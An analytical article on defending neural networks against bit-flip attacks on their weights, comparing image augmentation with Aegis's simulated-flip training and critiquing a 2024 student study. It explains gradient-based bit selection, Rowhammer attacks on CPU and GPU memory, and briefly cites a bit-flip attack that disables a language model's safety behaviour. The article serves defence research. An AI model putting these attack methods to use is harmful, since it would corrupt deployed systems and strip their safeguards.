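# Data augmentation compared with adversarial and attack-simulating training as protection against corrupted network weights

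## Corrupted weights, perturbed inputs and the three kinds of training

A neural network computes its predictions from its weights, which are numbers set during training and held in memory while the network is in use. A faulty memory cell or an attacker who knows how to disturb the memory can change a weight. This is called parameter corruption, and the network continues to make predictions, but from the wrong numbers. Some defences simulate the corruption during training and adjust the network, or parts added to it, until the predictions remain accurate despite the corruption.

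*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attaches small extra classifiers to a network's hidden layers and trains them on simulated bit flips. *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the simulated flips with ordinary image augmentation, such as rotating, shifting and blurring, and the attack it tested succeeded somewhat less often. This would be convenient if it held in general, because augmentation takes little extra compute and most people who train image classifiers already use it. Augmentation also requires no assumptions about the attacker, whereas simulating an attack means assuming which bits are flipped, how many, how the attacker finds them, and what number format the weights use. But augmentation changes images, not weights, so it is not obvious why it should protect against corrupted weights, and if the result was an accident of one small experiment,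 a defender who relies on it has no protection.

### What one flipped bit does

Deployed networks often keep each weight as an 8-bit integer, which saves memory and energy. In the scheme that Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors*, describe, the designer picks a largest permitted magnitude $w_{\max}$ and cuts the range into equal steps of size

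$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max}}{2^{7}-1} = \frac{w_{\max}}{127}.$$

The memory then holds only the number of steps. If $w_{\max}$ is 0.5, the step is 0.00394, and a weight of about 0.02 becomes the integer 5. The format is two's complement, in which the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The damage from a flip depends almost entirely on which bit it hits:

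| Bit flipped | Bits in memory | Integer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 00000101 | 5 | 0.020 |
| lowest | 00000100 | 4 | 0.016 |
| second highest | 01000101 | 69 | 0.27 |
| highest (sign) | 10000101 | −123 | −0.48 |

Flipping bit number $j$, counted from 0 at the low end, moves the weight by $2^j$ steps. Flipping the sign bit therefore moves any weight by 128 steps, a little more than $w_{\max}$. Stutz and colleagues point out that this is quite unlike Gaussian noise or rounding error, because a handful of flips changes a few weights by a large amount and leaves nearly all the others exactly as they were.

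Floating-point formats allow far bigger jumps. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, give the example of 0.15625, which a 32-bit float represents as $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the value to $1.25 \times 2^{125}$. They flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers and found that roughly half of the parameters had at least one bit that, when flipped alone, reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. Low-precision storage cut that share to 1–2 percent in their tests on handwritten digits. So 8-bit weights limit the damage one flip can do, and an attacker usually needs several well-chosen flips.

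### Random faults and chosen flips

Random faults corrupt bits regardless of what those bits do. A chip designer can deliberately accept such faults to save energy by running memory below its safe voltage, where the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops. Stutz and colleagues estimate that tolerating errors in 1 percent of a network's bits could save about 30 percent of the memory's energy. Networks tolerate a fair amount of random damage. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a small image classifier lost no more than 5 percent accuracy with 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters corrupted.

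The average obscures rare, severe failures, though. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials of random bit flips in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, at a rate of three flips per 10,000 bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 wrecked its ability to predict text. In representative cases, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse.

A bit-flip attack goes looking for such bits. In an untargeted attack the aim is to drive accuracy down to chance. The standard search, from *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), works in rounds. Within each layer it ranks bits by gradient, flips the most promising ones and records the loss; then it compares layers and keeps the flips that did the most harm. The reason for ranking by gradient is a first-order estimate. Flipping bit $j$ of weight $w_i$ changes the loss by about

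$$\pm\, 2^{j}\Delta \,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i},$$

so a high bit in a weight with a steep gradient is the natural candidate. The estimate is poor for a jump as large as a sign flip, which makes the second step, measuring the loss with the bit actually flipped, worth its cost. The result can be drastic. Wang and colleagues cite an attack that flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and took its accuracy on the thousand-class ImageNet benchmark from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent, which is what guessing would achieve. Random errors at the 1 percent rate would flip some 930,000 bits of the same network. The number of flips, in other words, says little until one knows who chose them.

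A targeted attack aims for one particular outcome and leaves the rest of the network's behaviour unchanged, so an operator who monitors overall accuracy will not notice it. In the sample-wise form, the tampered network misclassifies a single chosen input. Wang and colleagues cite a version that needs fewer than eight bit flips on average in an 8-bit ResNet-18. The other form works like a backdoor. The attacker designs a pattern, called a trigger, and flips bits so that the network assigns any image containing it to a class the attacker chose.

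Whether an attacker can flip chosen bits depends on the hardware. The usual method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits change. Hong and colleagues studied a Rowhammer attacker who shares a cloud machine with the victim. *DeepHammer* (2020) restricted the search to bits that the victim's memory could flip in the required direction, and *BitFlipScope* (2025) reports that 2 to 24 flips were then enough to break 11 architectures. Attacks on GPU memory came later. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first flips on an NVIDIA workstation card, and one flip in the exponent of a 16-bit weight cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to under 0.5 percent. Error-correcting memory blocked that attack, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, induced 500 to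 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks and got past the correction. They found no flips on HBM, the type of memory in most server-class cards, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used flips to gain read and write access to all of a GPU's memory, including program code, and no way of training the weights helps against that. Language models are vulnerable too. *BitFlipScope* cites three flips that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B from 67.3 percent to zero, and *TFL* (2026) cites an attack that disabled a model's safety behaviour with fewer than 25. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that bits selected on a language model also cut accuracy by at least half in image-and-text models built on top of it.

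### Augmentation, adversarial training and attack simulation

Generic augmentation trains on altered copies of the images and keeps the original labels. Saragih and colleagues used five alterations:

- Rotation turns the image by a random angle.
- Translation shifts it sideways, up or down.
- Scaling enlarges or shrinks it.
- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes fine detail.
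- Random erasing overwrites a randomly placed rectangle, so that the network cannot depend on any one part of the picture.

The labels survive only if the changes stay modest: a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. Write $f(x;w)$ for the network's output on image $x$ with weights $w$, $y$ for the correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $t$ for a randomly drawn alteration. Augmentation then looks for weights that do well on average:

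$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x);w),\,y\big).$$

Adversarial training replaces the random alteration with the most harmful one the rules permit. The usual rule is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Here is that objective, with its counterpart for weights underneath:

$$\text{inputs:}\quad \min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;w),\,y\big)$$

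$$\text{weights:}\quad \min_w \; \max_{d_H(\tilde v,\,Q(w)) \le k} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;Q^{-1}(\tilde v)),\,y\big)$$

In the second line, $Q$ turns weights into stored integers and $Q^{-1}$ turns them back. The corrupted version of those integers is $\tilde v$, and $d_H$ counts the bits in which the two versions differ, so the attacker can flip at most $k$ bits. Stutz and colleagues train on a version of this objective that allows at most one flip per weight and adds the loss on the uncorrupted network.

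The maximum and the average appear in opposite orders in the two lines because an attacker who perturbs inputs can tailor $\delta$ to each image, while an attacker who corrupts weights must choose one set of flips for all images. The first line also allows a small change to every pixel, whereas the second allows large changes to a few weights.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

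$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This would be the best possible attack within the bound if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. Because it is not, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step moves any pixel that has left the bound back inside it. Despite its name, PGD increases the loss here. It generally finds more damaging inputs than FGSM but takes correspondingly more computation, because each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network.

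Stutz and colleagues apply the same procedure to weights. They take a gradient step on the weights as ordinary decimal numbers, then convert the result to integers. To stay within the budget, they keep only the changes to the $k$ weights that moved furthest, and only the most significant changed bit in each. They warn that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

Attack-simulating training covers more than the worst-case formula. It also includes training on random bit flips, which replaces the maximum with an average over random errors, and ROB, the procedure in Aegis that adjusts only the internal classifiers and leaves the network's original weights unchanged. All of these methods use corrupted weights at some point in training. Generic augmentation and adversarial training on inputs never do, so any protection they give against flipped bits is indirect.

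### What the measures count

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly with its weights intact. Perturbed accuracy is the same share after label-preserving changes to the images, again with intact weights. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs, such as images carrying the trigger, that a network with tampered weights assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

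Only ASR directly measures the effect of parameter corruption, and there is no reason to expect it to follow the two accuracies. Training on rotated and blurred digits will raise accuracy on such digits, whether or not it protects against bit flips. ASR can also fall without the network classifying more images correctly. If a defence scatters the triggered images over many wrong classes instead of the attacker's one, ASR drops but the network still gets those images wrong. Even a network that ignores the trigger and makes no mistakes will have an ASR of about 10 percent if the test set has ten equally common classes and includes images from the attacker's class. ASR also depends on how many flips the attacker used, which is why Wang and colleagues aim to raise the number of flips an attack requires and do not claim to rule attacks out. ASR is the wrong measure for untargeted attacks, so researchers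 report the accuracy that remains after a given number of flips, or the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance.

In one of Saragih and colleagues' experiments, ROB did worse on perturbed accuracy but slightly better on ASR. They took a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and added internal classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Perturbed accuracy was 60.6 percent with ROB and 70.3 percent without it, while ASR was 13.4 percent with ROB and 14.9 percent without it. Both success rates are close to 10 percent, so the floor might account for most of them.

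## How Aegis trains on simulated bit flips

Aegis has two parts. Random exits let an image leave the network early, at a point the attacker cannot predict, and ROB trains the classifiers at those exits on simulated flips. Wang and colleagues designed both parts with three targeted attacks in mind:

| Attack | Goal | Layers it changes | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | Any image with the trigger goes to the attacker's class | Final layer only | Yes |
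| ProFlip | Any image with the trigger goes to the attacker's class | Any layer | Yes |
| TA-LBF | One chosen image goes to the attacker's class | Final layer only | No |

TBT, TA-LBF and ProFlip all select bit flips by their effect on the network's final output, which is a weakness if some images exit before the final layer. TBT and TA-LBF change only the final layer, so an image that exits earlier has passed only through intact weights. ProFlip is harder to avoid because it can corrupt an early layer, which distorts the values passed to every later layer.

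The attacker in this setting knows the network, the defence and all its settings, and lacks only the random numbers the defence generates while it runs.

### Random exits

The defender freezes the weights of a trained network and attaches internal classifiers to its hidden layers. Each classifier has one convolutional layer, which filters the hidden layer's output, and one dense layer, which turns the result into a score for every class. Training only these classifiers took Wang and colleagues between an eighth and a third of the time needed to train the whole network. They took the design from the shallow-deep network (SDN), which other researchers proposed in 2019 to save computation on images that are easy to classify after a few layers.

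An SDN uses a fixed rule to decide when to stop. At each exit in turn, the internal classifier computes a probability for every class, and if the largest probability is above a threshold $\tau$, the network stops and outputs that class. Images therefore leave in a predictable pattern. In one test with VGG16, an image classifier larger than ResNet-32, more than 75 percent of the images left through three exits. An attacker who knows this can concentrate on the layers that feed those exits.

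Aegis therefore draws a new random set $S$ of $q$ exits for every image, counting the final layer as one of the exits. The answer comes from the earliest exit in the set that is confident enough:

$$i^*(x) = \min\{\, i \in S : \max_c\, C_i(x)_c > \tau \,\}, \qquad |S| = q,$$

where $C_i(x)_c$ is the probability that the classifier at exit $i$ gives to class $c$. If no exit in $S$ passes the threshold, the deepest one answers anyway. Wang and colleagues used thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95 and drew three to five exits. Their VGG16 had about 15 exits, so with $q = 3$ the final layer is in the set for roughly one image in five, and even then it answers only if neither of the other two exits was confident. Flips confined to the final layer cannot affect the rest.

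A smaller $q$ makes the exits less predictable but raises the chance that none of them gives a confident prediction. Wang and colleagues chose both $\tau$ and $q$ on training data, without reference to any attack, so that images would be spread evenly across the exits and clean accuracy would stay high. Small changes to either setting moved ASR by about two points at most. With a large change, to $\tau = 0.7$ and $q = 8$, they say most images would exit from the shallow layers and accuracy would drop significantly.

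### ROB step by step

Random exits do little about a flip in an early layer, because every internal classifier after that layer receives a distorted input. ROB prepares the classifiers for such inputs:

1. Copy the trained network.
2. Run ordinary training images through the copy and compute the gradient of the final layer's loss with respect to every stored bit.
3. Rank the bits by the absolute size of the gradient and flip the top $k$.
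4. Recompute the gradients, since the old ones no longer describe the altered copy, and flip again. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Run each training image through the original network and through the flipped copy, and collect the output of every hidden layer that has an internal classifier.
6. Train each internal classifier to predict the correct label from both outputs.

Write $F_i(x)$ for the output of hidden layer $i$ in the original network, $\hat F_i(x)$ for the same layer's output in the flipped copy, and $\theta_i$ for the weights of the internal classifier $C_i$. If both kinds of output count equally, the last step is

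$$\min_{\theta_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(C_i(F_i(x);\theta_i),\,y\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(C_i(\hat F_i(x);\theta_i),\,y\big) \Big].$$

ROB updates only $\theta_i$ and uses the flipped copy only to produce training data. This suits a defender who cannot retrain the network, but it leaves the network's own final layer as fragile as before.

The simulated attack is cruder than the real ones. It has no trigger or target class, because Wang and colleagues did not want the defence to depend on knowing the attack. It picks bits by how much they harm the final layer's output, and these may not be the bits that most disturb an internal classifier halfway through the network. A classifier attached before the first flipped layer gains nothing, since its clean and flipped training inputs are identical. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *BITSHIELD* that vulnerable weight bits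 typically cluster in the first or last few layers. If ROB's flips fall mostly in the last layers, few of the internal classifiers train on altered inputs. ROB also flips bits only in the original network, so it does not prepare an internal classifier for flips in the classifier's own weights.

### Why ROB is not adversarial training

Wang and colleagues distinguish ROB, which flips bits in the weights, from adversarial training, which perturbs the image. For an image $x$, perturbation $\delta$, clean weights $w$ and flipped weights $\hat w$, the hidden output during training is $F_i(x+\delta;\,w)$ under adversarial training and $F_i(x;\,\hat w)$ under ROB. They also cite earlier findings that adversarial training does not stop bit-flip attacks.

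ROB also differs from adversarial training in a way the Aegis paper does not stress. Adversarial training recomputes its perturbations as the network changes, so the attack adapts to the defence. ROB builds its flipped copy before the internal classifiers train on it, and does not then search for flips that would defeat the improved classifiers.

Still, the distinction is less sharp for an internal classifier. ROB never corrupts the weights it is adjusting. Like augmentation, it gives the classifier altered inputs with unchanged labels, but the inputs are hidden outputs instead of pictures. This similarity makes it more reasonable to try altered pictures in place of simulated flips, as Saragih and colleagues did.

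### How much of the protection comes from ROB

Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-32 and VGG16 on the image sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), STL-10 (ten classes but only 5,000 training images) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). Each attack could flip 50 bits, which they estimate would take several hours with Rowhammer.

Across the eight pairs of dataset and network, Aegis reduced TBT's success rate from 64.1–100 percent to 10.1–36.0 percent, and TA-LBF's from 51.8–100 percent to 0.3–20.1 percent. ROB probably contributed little to either result, because these attacks leave the hidden layers intact. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, an SDN with fixed exits did slightly better than the full Aegis defense. TBT succeeded 16.3 percent of the time against the SDN and 19.9 percent against Aegis, while TA-LBF succeeded 3.5 and 6.3 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues also carried out TBT physically,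 using Rowhammer to flip ten bits in a ResNet-32 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. The attack succeeded on 77.8 percent of images without Aegis and 2.0 percent with it.

ProFlip can corrupt the layers that feed the internal classifiers, so Wang and colleagues used it to measure what ROB adds. They ran the basic attack and an adaptive version, in which the attacker knows about the internal classifiers and includes all of them in the search for bits to flip. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, and its last two columns show unweighted means over the eight pairs.

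| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32: basic | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32: adaptive | Mean of eight: basic | Mean of eight: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | – | 88.4 | – |
| Fixed exits (SDN) | 47.3 | 74.2 | 52.6 | 74.7 |
| Random exits | 24.1 | 45.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| Random exits and ROB | 19.8 | 38.4 | 22.1 | 36.8 |

Most of Aegis's protection comes from its random exits, which alone account for 59 of the roughly 66 points by which it lowers average ASR against basic ProFlip. ROB contributes the remaining 6.9 points, and 8.9 points against the adaptive attack. ROB is still worth having because it removes about a quarter of the basic attack's successes that remain with exits alone, and about a fifth of the adaptive attack's. Keeping the exits but replacing ROB with another kind of training would probably change ASR by only a few points.

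The gain from ROB also varies a lot. Against basic ProFlip, it ranges from 2.3 points for ResNet-32 on STL-10 to 13.3 points for the same network on Tiny-ImageNet. Against the adaptive attack, it ranges from 3.7 to 17.7 points. Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and report a variance in ASR below 2 percent, but they describe the random choice of exits as the only source of randomness in Aegis. The repeats therefore provide little evidence of how much the results would change if they trained the internal classifiers again from a different starting point. The smallest gains could be due to chance differences in training, but the overall effect is unlikely to be, because ROB lowered ASR in all sixteen comparisons.

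### Attackers who know about the exits

Aegis is less effective when the attacker plans for it. The adaptive versions of TBT and TA-LBF flip bits in the final layers of the internal classifiers as well as in the network's own final layer. With these attacks, ASR under Aegis rose to between 27.0 and 58.1 percent for TBT, and to between 10.2 and 60.8 percent for TA-LBF. The 60.8 percent was on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, where the basic attack had reached only 6.3 percent. ROB does not simulate flips in the internal classifiers, so the defence has to rely on the attacker's 50 flips being too few to cover every exit. Fixed exits did much worse, with adaptive TA-LBF succeeding against them at least 78 percent of the time.

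Wang and colleagues also restricted ProFlip to the first three hidden layers, which come before most exits. This version beat the other adaptive version of ProFlip on six of the eight pairs and reached 51.7 percent on STL-10 with VGG16. It also lowered the network's clean accuracy by 6.2 to 27.8 points, compared with about 2 points for ordinary ProFlip, so an operator who monitors accuracy would probably notice.

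A larger flip budget also helps the attacker. With 500 flips, basic ProFlip reached a 58.3 percent success rate on CIFAR-100 with VGG16, although it needed far fewer to reach 100 percent on the undefended network. Aegis was not meant to stop untargeted attacks, but it increased the number of flips they needed to reduce accuracy to chance by a factor of 2 to 38.

The people who built the defence also designed all of these adaptive attacks, so the attacks' success rates are best read as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

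### The cost, and a re-run from 2026

In the original tests, Aegis lowered clean accuracy by 0.28 to 1.96 points, less than fixed exits did on every pair. The average time per image fell to 46–59 percent of the original because most images exited early. However, the internal classifiers increased the memory needed for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes.

Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, measured a much larger loss of clean accuracy when they ran the official Aegis code. With the same two networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell by 4.73 to 17.20 points. The average loss over those six pairs was 10.1 points, compared with 1.3 in the original paper. The two papers differed most on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, where Wang and colleagues reported a loss of 1.26 points and Duan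 and colleagues measured 17.20.

It is hard to know which figure is right. Duan and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so they had less reason to tune Aegis carefully, and a poor choice of threshold alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Their set-up also seems to have put other defences at a disadvantage. They tested two methods that store weights as single bits, and in eleven of twelve comparisons these lost more accuracy than Wang and colleagues had measured. The safest conclusion is that a loss below 2 points is possible, but using the published code does not guarantee it.

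The re-run's security results were more favourable to Aegis. With budgets of 25 to 100 flips, it still had the lowest ASR against ProFlip of all the defences Duan and colleagues compared, including their own. Their ASR counts any correctly classified image that the attack causes to be misclassified, whatever the new class, so their percentages are not comparable with those above. Aegis was less reliable when the attacker made small changes to a large share of the weights instead of flipping a few bits, and on several benchmarks it did worse than the single-bit methods. ROB's training data come from a network with selected bits flipped, so there was no particular reason to expect it to protect against small changes to many weights.

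*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reports the same attack success rates for Aegis as the 2023 paper, and Qiu and Zhang co-wrote both, so its comparison is not an independent check.

Networks compiled into standalone programs cannot use Aegis because, as Chen and colleagues point out, current neural network compilers do not support exits chosen at run time. An attacker can also flip bits in the code of such programs instead of the weights. Success on image classifiers may not carry over to language models. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes earlier bit-flip defences as built for image classifiers or untargeted attacks, and of limited use for agents that run on a language model.

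## The experiment that compared augmentation with simulated bit flips

Saragih and colleagues were students at the University of Toronto and wrote their study of Aegis as coursework in April 2024. Much of it concerns how Aegis behaves on very simple images. The comparison with augmentation is limited evidence, since it consists of only twelve attack success rates and a short discussion. But it seems to be the only experiment to use both kinds of training on the same networks.

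### What they trained and attacked

They trained ResNet-32 and VGG16 once on CIFAR-10 and once on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, producing four networks. Training took 60 passes through CIFAR-10 or 30 through MNIST, and only the final layer made predictions at this stage. They then froze all four networks, attached internal classifiers and trained the classifiers for another 30 passes in one of three ways: with ROB, with the five image alterations instead, or with neither (the untreated group).

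Saragih and colleagues trained all the internal classifiers on MNIST, including those attached to networks trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs. They wanted to test how well Aegis works when someone adapts a network trained on a general dataset to a simpler one. The attack was basic ProFlip, limited to 50 flips. All twelve sets of classifiers used random exits, so the comparison concerns only what the classifiers were trained on.

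The augmented classifiers may have had more training than the others. The description of the method reads as if all three groups started from the same point, but in discussing a later test, Saragih and colleagues write that they trained the augmented classifiers on top of the untreated ones. If so, the augmented classifiers had two rounds of training and the ROB classifiers had one. Thirty more passes through unaltered digits might not have helped the untreated classifiers much, since they already recognised about 99 percent of digits on three of the four networks. But nobody ran that control, so some of the advantage of augmentation could come from the extra training.

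### Why augmentation might do the same job as ROB

Saragih and colleagues expected the two methods to be similar because both try to fill in parts of the learned distribution that the training data cover thinly. Ordinary images produce hidden outputs that cluster in certain regions, so an internal classifier sees few training examples from elsewhere. Flipped bits can push the outputs into those sparse regions. ROB adds labelled examples from there, and augmentation adds unfamiliar examples by altering the image. In the notation used for Aegis, augmentation replaces ROB's extra training inputs $F_i(x;\hat w)$ with $F_i(t(x);w)$.

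Augmentation can help against bit flips only if the output that a corrupted network produces for an ordinary 7 resembles the output that an intact network produces for some rotated, blurred or partly erased 7. This is possible, but a flipped high bit changes one weight by a large amount, and there is no obvious reason why rotating a digit should affect the hidden layer in a similar way. One could check by collecting both kinds of output and measuring how far each corrupted one lies from the nearest augmented one with the same label. Saragih and colleagues tested the attack itself without making this check.

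After seeing the results, they also argued that altered images probably teach a classifier more than a flipped network's outputs do, and that the more general features it learns help it against unfamiliar attacks. This differs from their first argument because if augmentation works by making a classifier better in general, it need not fill the same gaps as ROB.

### The results

All figures below are percentages, and a lower ASR is better for the defender. The FGSM columns show accuracy on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$.

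| Frozen network | Training of internal classifiers | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | ASR | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, MNIST | ROB | 99.3 | 78.1 | 22.4 | 86.0 | 10.1 |
| | Untreated | 98.7 | 65.4 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 10.3 |
| | Augmentation | 99.2 | 93.6 | 11.5 | 93.4 | 73.1 |
| VGG16, MNIST | ROB | 98.2 | 75.1 | 14.5 | 76.4 | 19.1 |
| | Untreated | 98.9 | 79.9 | 11.6 | 70.0 | 13.7 |
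| | Augmentation | 99.3 | 92.1 | 12.0 | 87.4 | 46.9 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ROB | 97.8 | 60.6 | 13.4 | 24.6 | 11.6 |
| | Untreated | 98.9 | 70.3 | 14.9 | 49.3 | 13.5 |
| | Augmentation | 98.7 | 92.0 | 12.7 | 82.0 | 37.6 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ROB | 90.2 | 40.6 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| | Untreated | 92.9 | 46.8 | 15.2 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| | Augmentation | 90.7 | 70.5 | 10.6 | 51.1 | 9.8 |

Augmentation has a lower ASR than ROB on all four networks. It also has a lower ASR than the untreated classifiers on every network except VGG16 trained on MNIST, where theirs is slightly lower. Saragih and colleagues take this as confirmation that augmentation plays a similar role to ROB.

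The other columns make it hard to accept that the two methods fill the same gaps. If they did, they would probably change a classifier's behaviour in roughly the same way. On perturbed images, augmentation beats no treatment by 12 to 28 points on every network, while ROB does worse than no treatment on three of the four. Against FGSM at 0.1, augmentation again helps on every network, but ROB helps only on the two trained on MNIST and hurts on the two trained on CIFAR-10. The two treatments seem to lower the same number for different reasons.

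### One network accounts for ROB's benefit

Averaged over the four networks, ASR is 19.2 percent without treatment, 16.2 percent with ROB and 11.7 percent with augmentation. ROB's apparent benefit comes entirely from the ResNet-32 trained on MNIST, whose untreated classifiers have an ASR of 34.9 percent. Without that network, the averages are 13.9 percent without treatment, 14.1 percent with ROB and 11.8 percent with augmentation.

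Those classifiers seem to have come from a poor training run. Their perturbed accuracy of 65.4 percent is well below the 72.7 percent of the same ResNet-32 without internal classifiers, and Saragih and colleagues single it out as an exception to the pattern they expected. The same classifiers also do much worse against FGSM at 0.1 than either of the treated sets. Retraining them from a different starting point might have lowered the 34.9 percent to around the 11.6 to 15.2 percent of the other untreated sets, and the experiment would then no longer have supported ROB.

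The comparison is meant to show that augmentation can replace ROB, but on three of the four networks ROB provided hardly any benefit to replace. The much larger Aegis evaluation by Wang and colleagues, in which ROB lowered ASR in every comparison, is better evidence that ROB has some effect. The 2024 results are more informative about how little these particular tests could detect than about whether ROB works.

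Saragih and colleagues report one figure for each set of classifiers and no repeated runs. Augmentation beats ROB by 2.5, 0.7 and 3.8 points on the three networks other than the ResNet-32 trained on MNIST. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images could account for a difference of at most about 0.9 points, which is enough to explain the smallest gap but not the other two. Variation between training runs is probably a bigger problem, and no one has measured it. If the two methods were equally good, augmentation would still come out ahead on all four networks one time in sixteen.

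Results also vary with the target class. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *ProFlip*, attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 once for each of the ten classes and needed 4 to 12 flips, depending on the class, to reach a success rate of at least 94 percent. Wang and colleagues drew the target at random for each experiment. Saragih and colleagues do not name the target they used or say whether it was the same for all three kinds of training. If it was not, some of the gaps in the table may exist because some classes are easier to attack than others.

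### What a success rate near 10 percent means

Ten of the twelve success rates are between 10.6 and 15.2 percent. If the test included images from the attacker's class, the floor is about 10 percent, and these rates are close to it.

The published definitions do not make clear whether the study's ASR included images that already belonged to the target class. Chen and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of inputs that the tampered network "mispredicts" as the target class, which suggests that real members of that class should not count, but they do not mention removing them. Saragih and colleagues describe it as the proportion of triggered examples that fool the network into predicting incorrectly. Taken literally, this would count every wrong answer, including ordinary errors unrelated to the attacker's class. The GitHub user paridhi26 provides the study's code in *Evaluating Robustness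 of Neural Networks against Bit Flipping Attacks* and lists ASR among its outputs, but does not explain which images it includes.

The figures themselves suggest that the target class was included. Not one of the twelve falls below 10 percent, though several belong to classifiers with 99 percent clean accuracy that seem to have mostly resisted the attack. Without the target class, one would expect at least some of these to fall to a few percent. If $f$ is the share of test images that belong to the target class, and the classifier still recognises all of them, the success rate $s$ on the remaining images follows from

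$$\text{ASR} = f + (1-f)\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\text{ASR}-f}{1-f}.$$

With $f$ at 10 percent, the results for the VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 become 4.9 percent for ROB, 5.8 percent untreated and 0.7 percent for augmentation. The correction makes augmentation look much better in relative terms than the original figures do, but it is too sensitive to $f$ to trust. In the MNIST test set, 5s make up 8.9 percent of the images and 1s make up 11.4 percent. If the target was 5, the figure for augmentation rises to 1.9 percent, and if the target was 1, it falls below zero.

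Saragih and colleagues also do not report how well the attack worked without any defence, which would be useful to know. The undefended networks that Wang and colleagues attacked were highly vulnerable, and even with random exits ProFlip succeeded on a quarter to a third of CIFAR-10 images, so ROB had room to lower the success rate. In the 2024 study, three of the four untreated sets were already within about five points of 10 percent, so neither ROB nor augmentation had much room to lower ASR further.

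### Did the flips reach the classifiers?

Because the main network was frozen, neither ROB nor augmentation can have changed how much damage a given bit flip does to its hidden layers. Basic ProFlip also designs its trigger and selects its flips using only the main network, so with the same target class, sample images and random choices, it would make the same attack on all three sets of classifiers. Any genuine difference in ASR must therefore come from how the internal classifiers respond to the hidden layers' outputs.

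This limits how far the results apply to ordinary practice. People who use augmentation normally apply it while training the whole network, which Saragih and colleagues did not test. They show at most that augmentation can help a small classifier attached to a network whose own weights do not change.

The flips may not have affected most of the predictions, because Saragih and colleagues do not report which layers their attack changed. In the original ProFlip experiments, by Chen and colleagues, the search on ResNet-18 chose weights in the final layer, which no internal classifier depends on. On VGG16, it chose the biases of the second-to-last convolutional layer, which comes after most of the places where one would attach an internal classifier. The search does not always choose such late layers. When Wang and colleagues repeated it 100 times on a VGG16 with internal classifiers, it could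 pick different layers.

Saragih and colleagues report that images exited the network mostly in the earlier layers during the attack, more so for ResNet-32 than for VGG16, whereas Wang and colleagues had found exits evenly spread. They attribute this to MNIST being easy, since even a shallow classifier is usually confident enough to classify simple digits. They suggest that harder images offset this bias by requiring deeper layers, and that the even spread Wang and colleagues found therefore depended on the difficulty of their images.

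This finding about Aegis is useful, but it weakens the comparison with augmentation. If the images left early and the flips landed late, most predictions came from classifiers whose inputs had passed only through intact weights, and ROB could not have helped with those. They also do not give the confidence threshold or the number of exits they drew, both of which Wang and colleagues had tuned for each dataset to keep the exits evenly spread.

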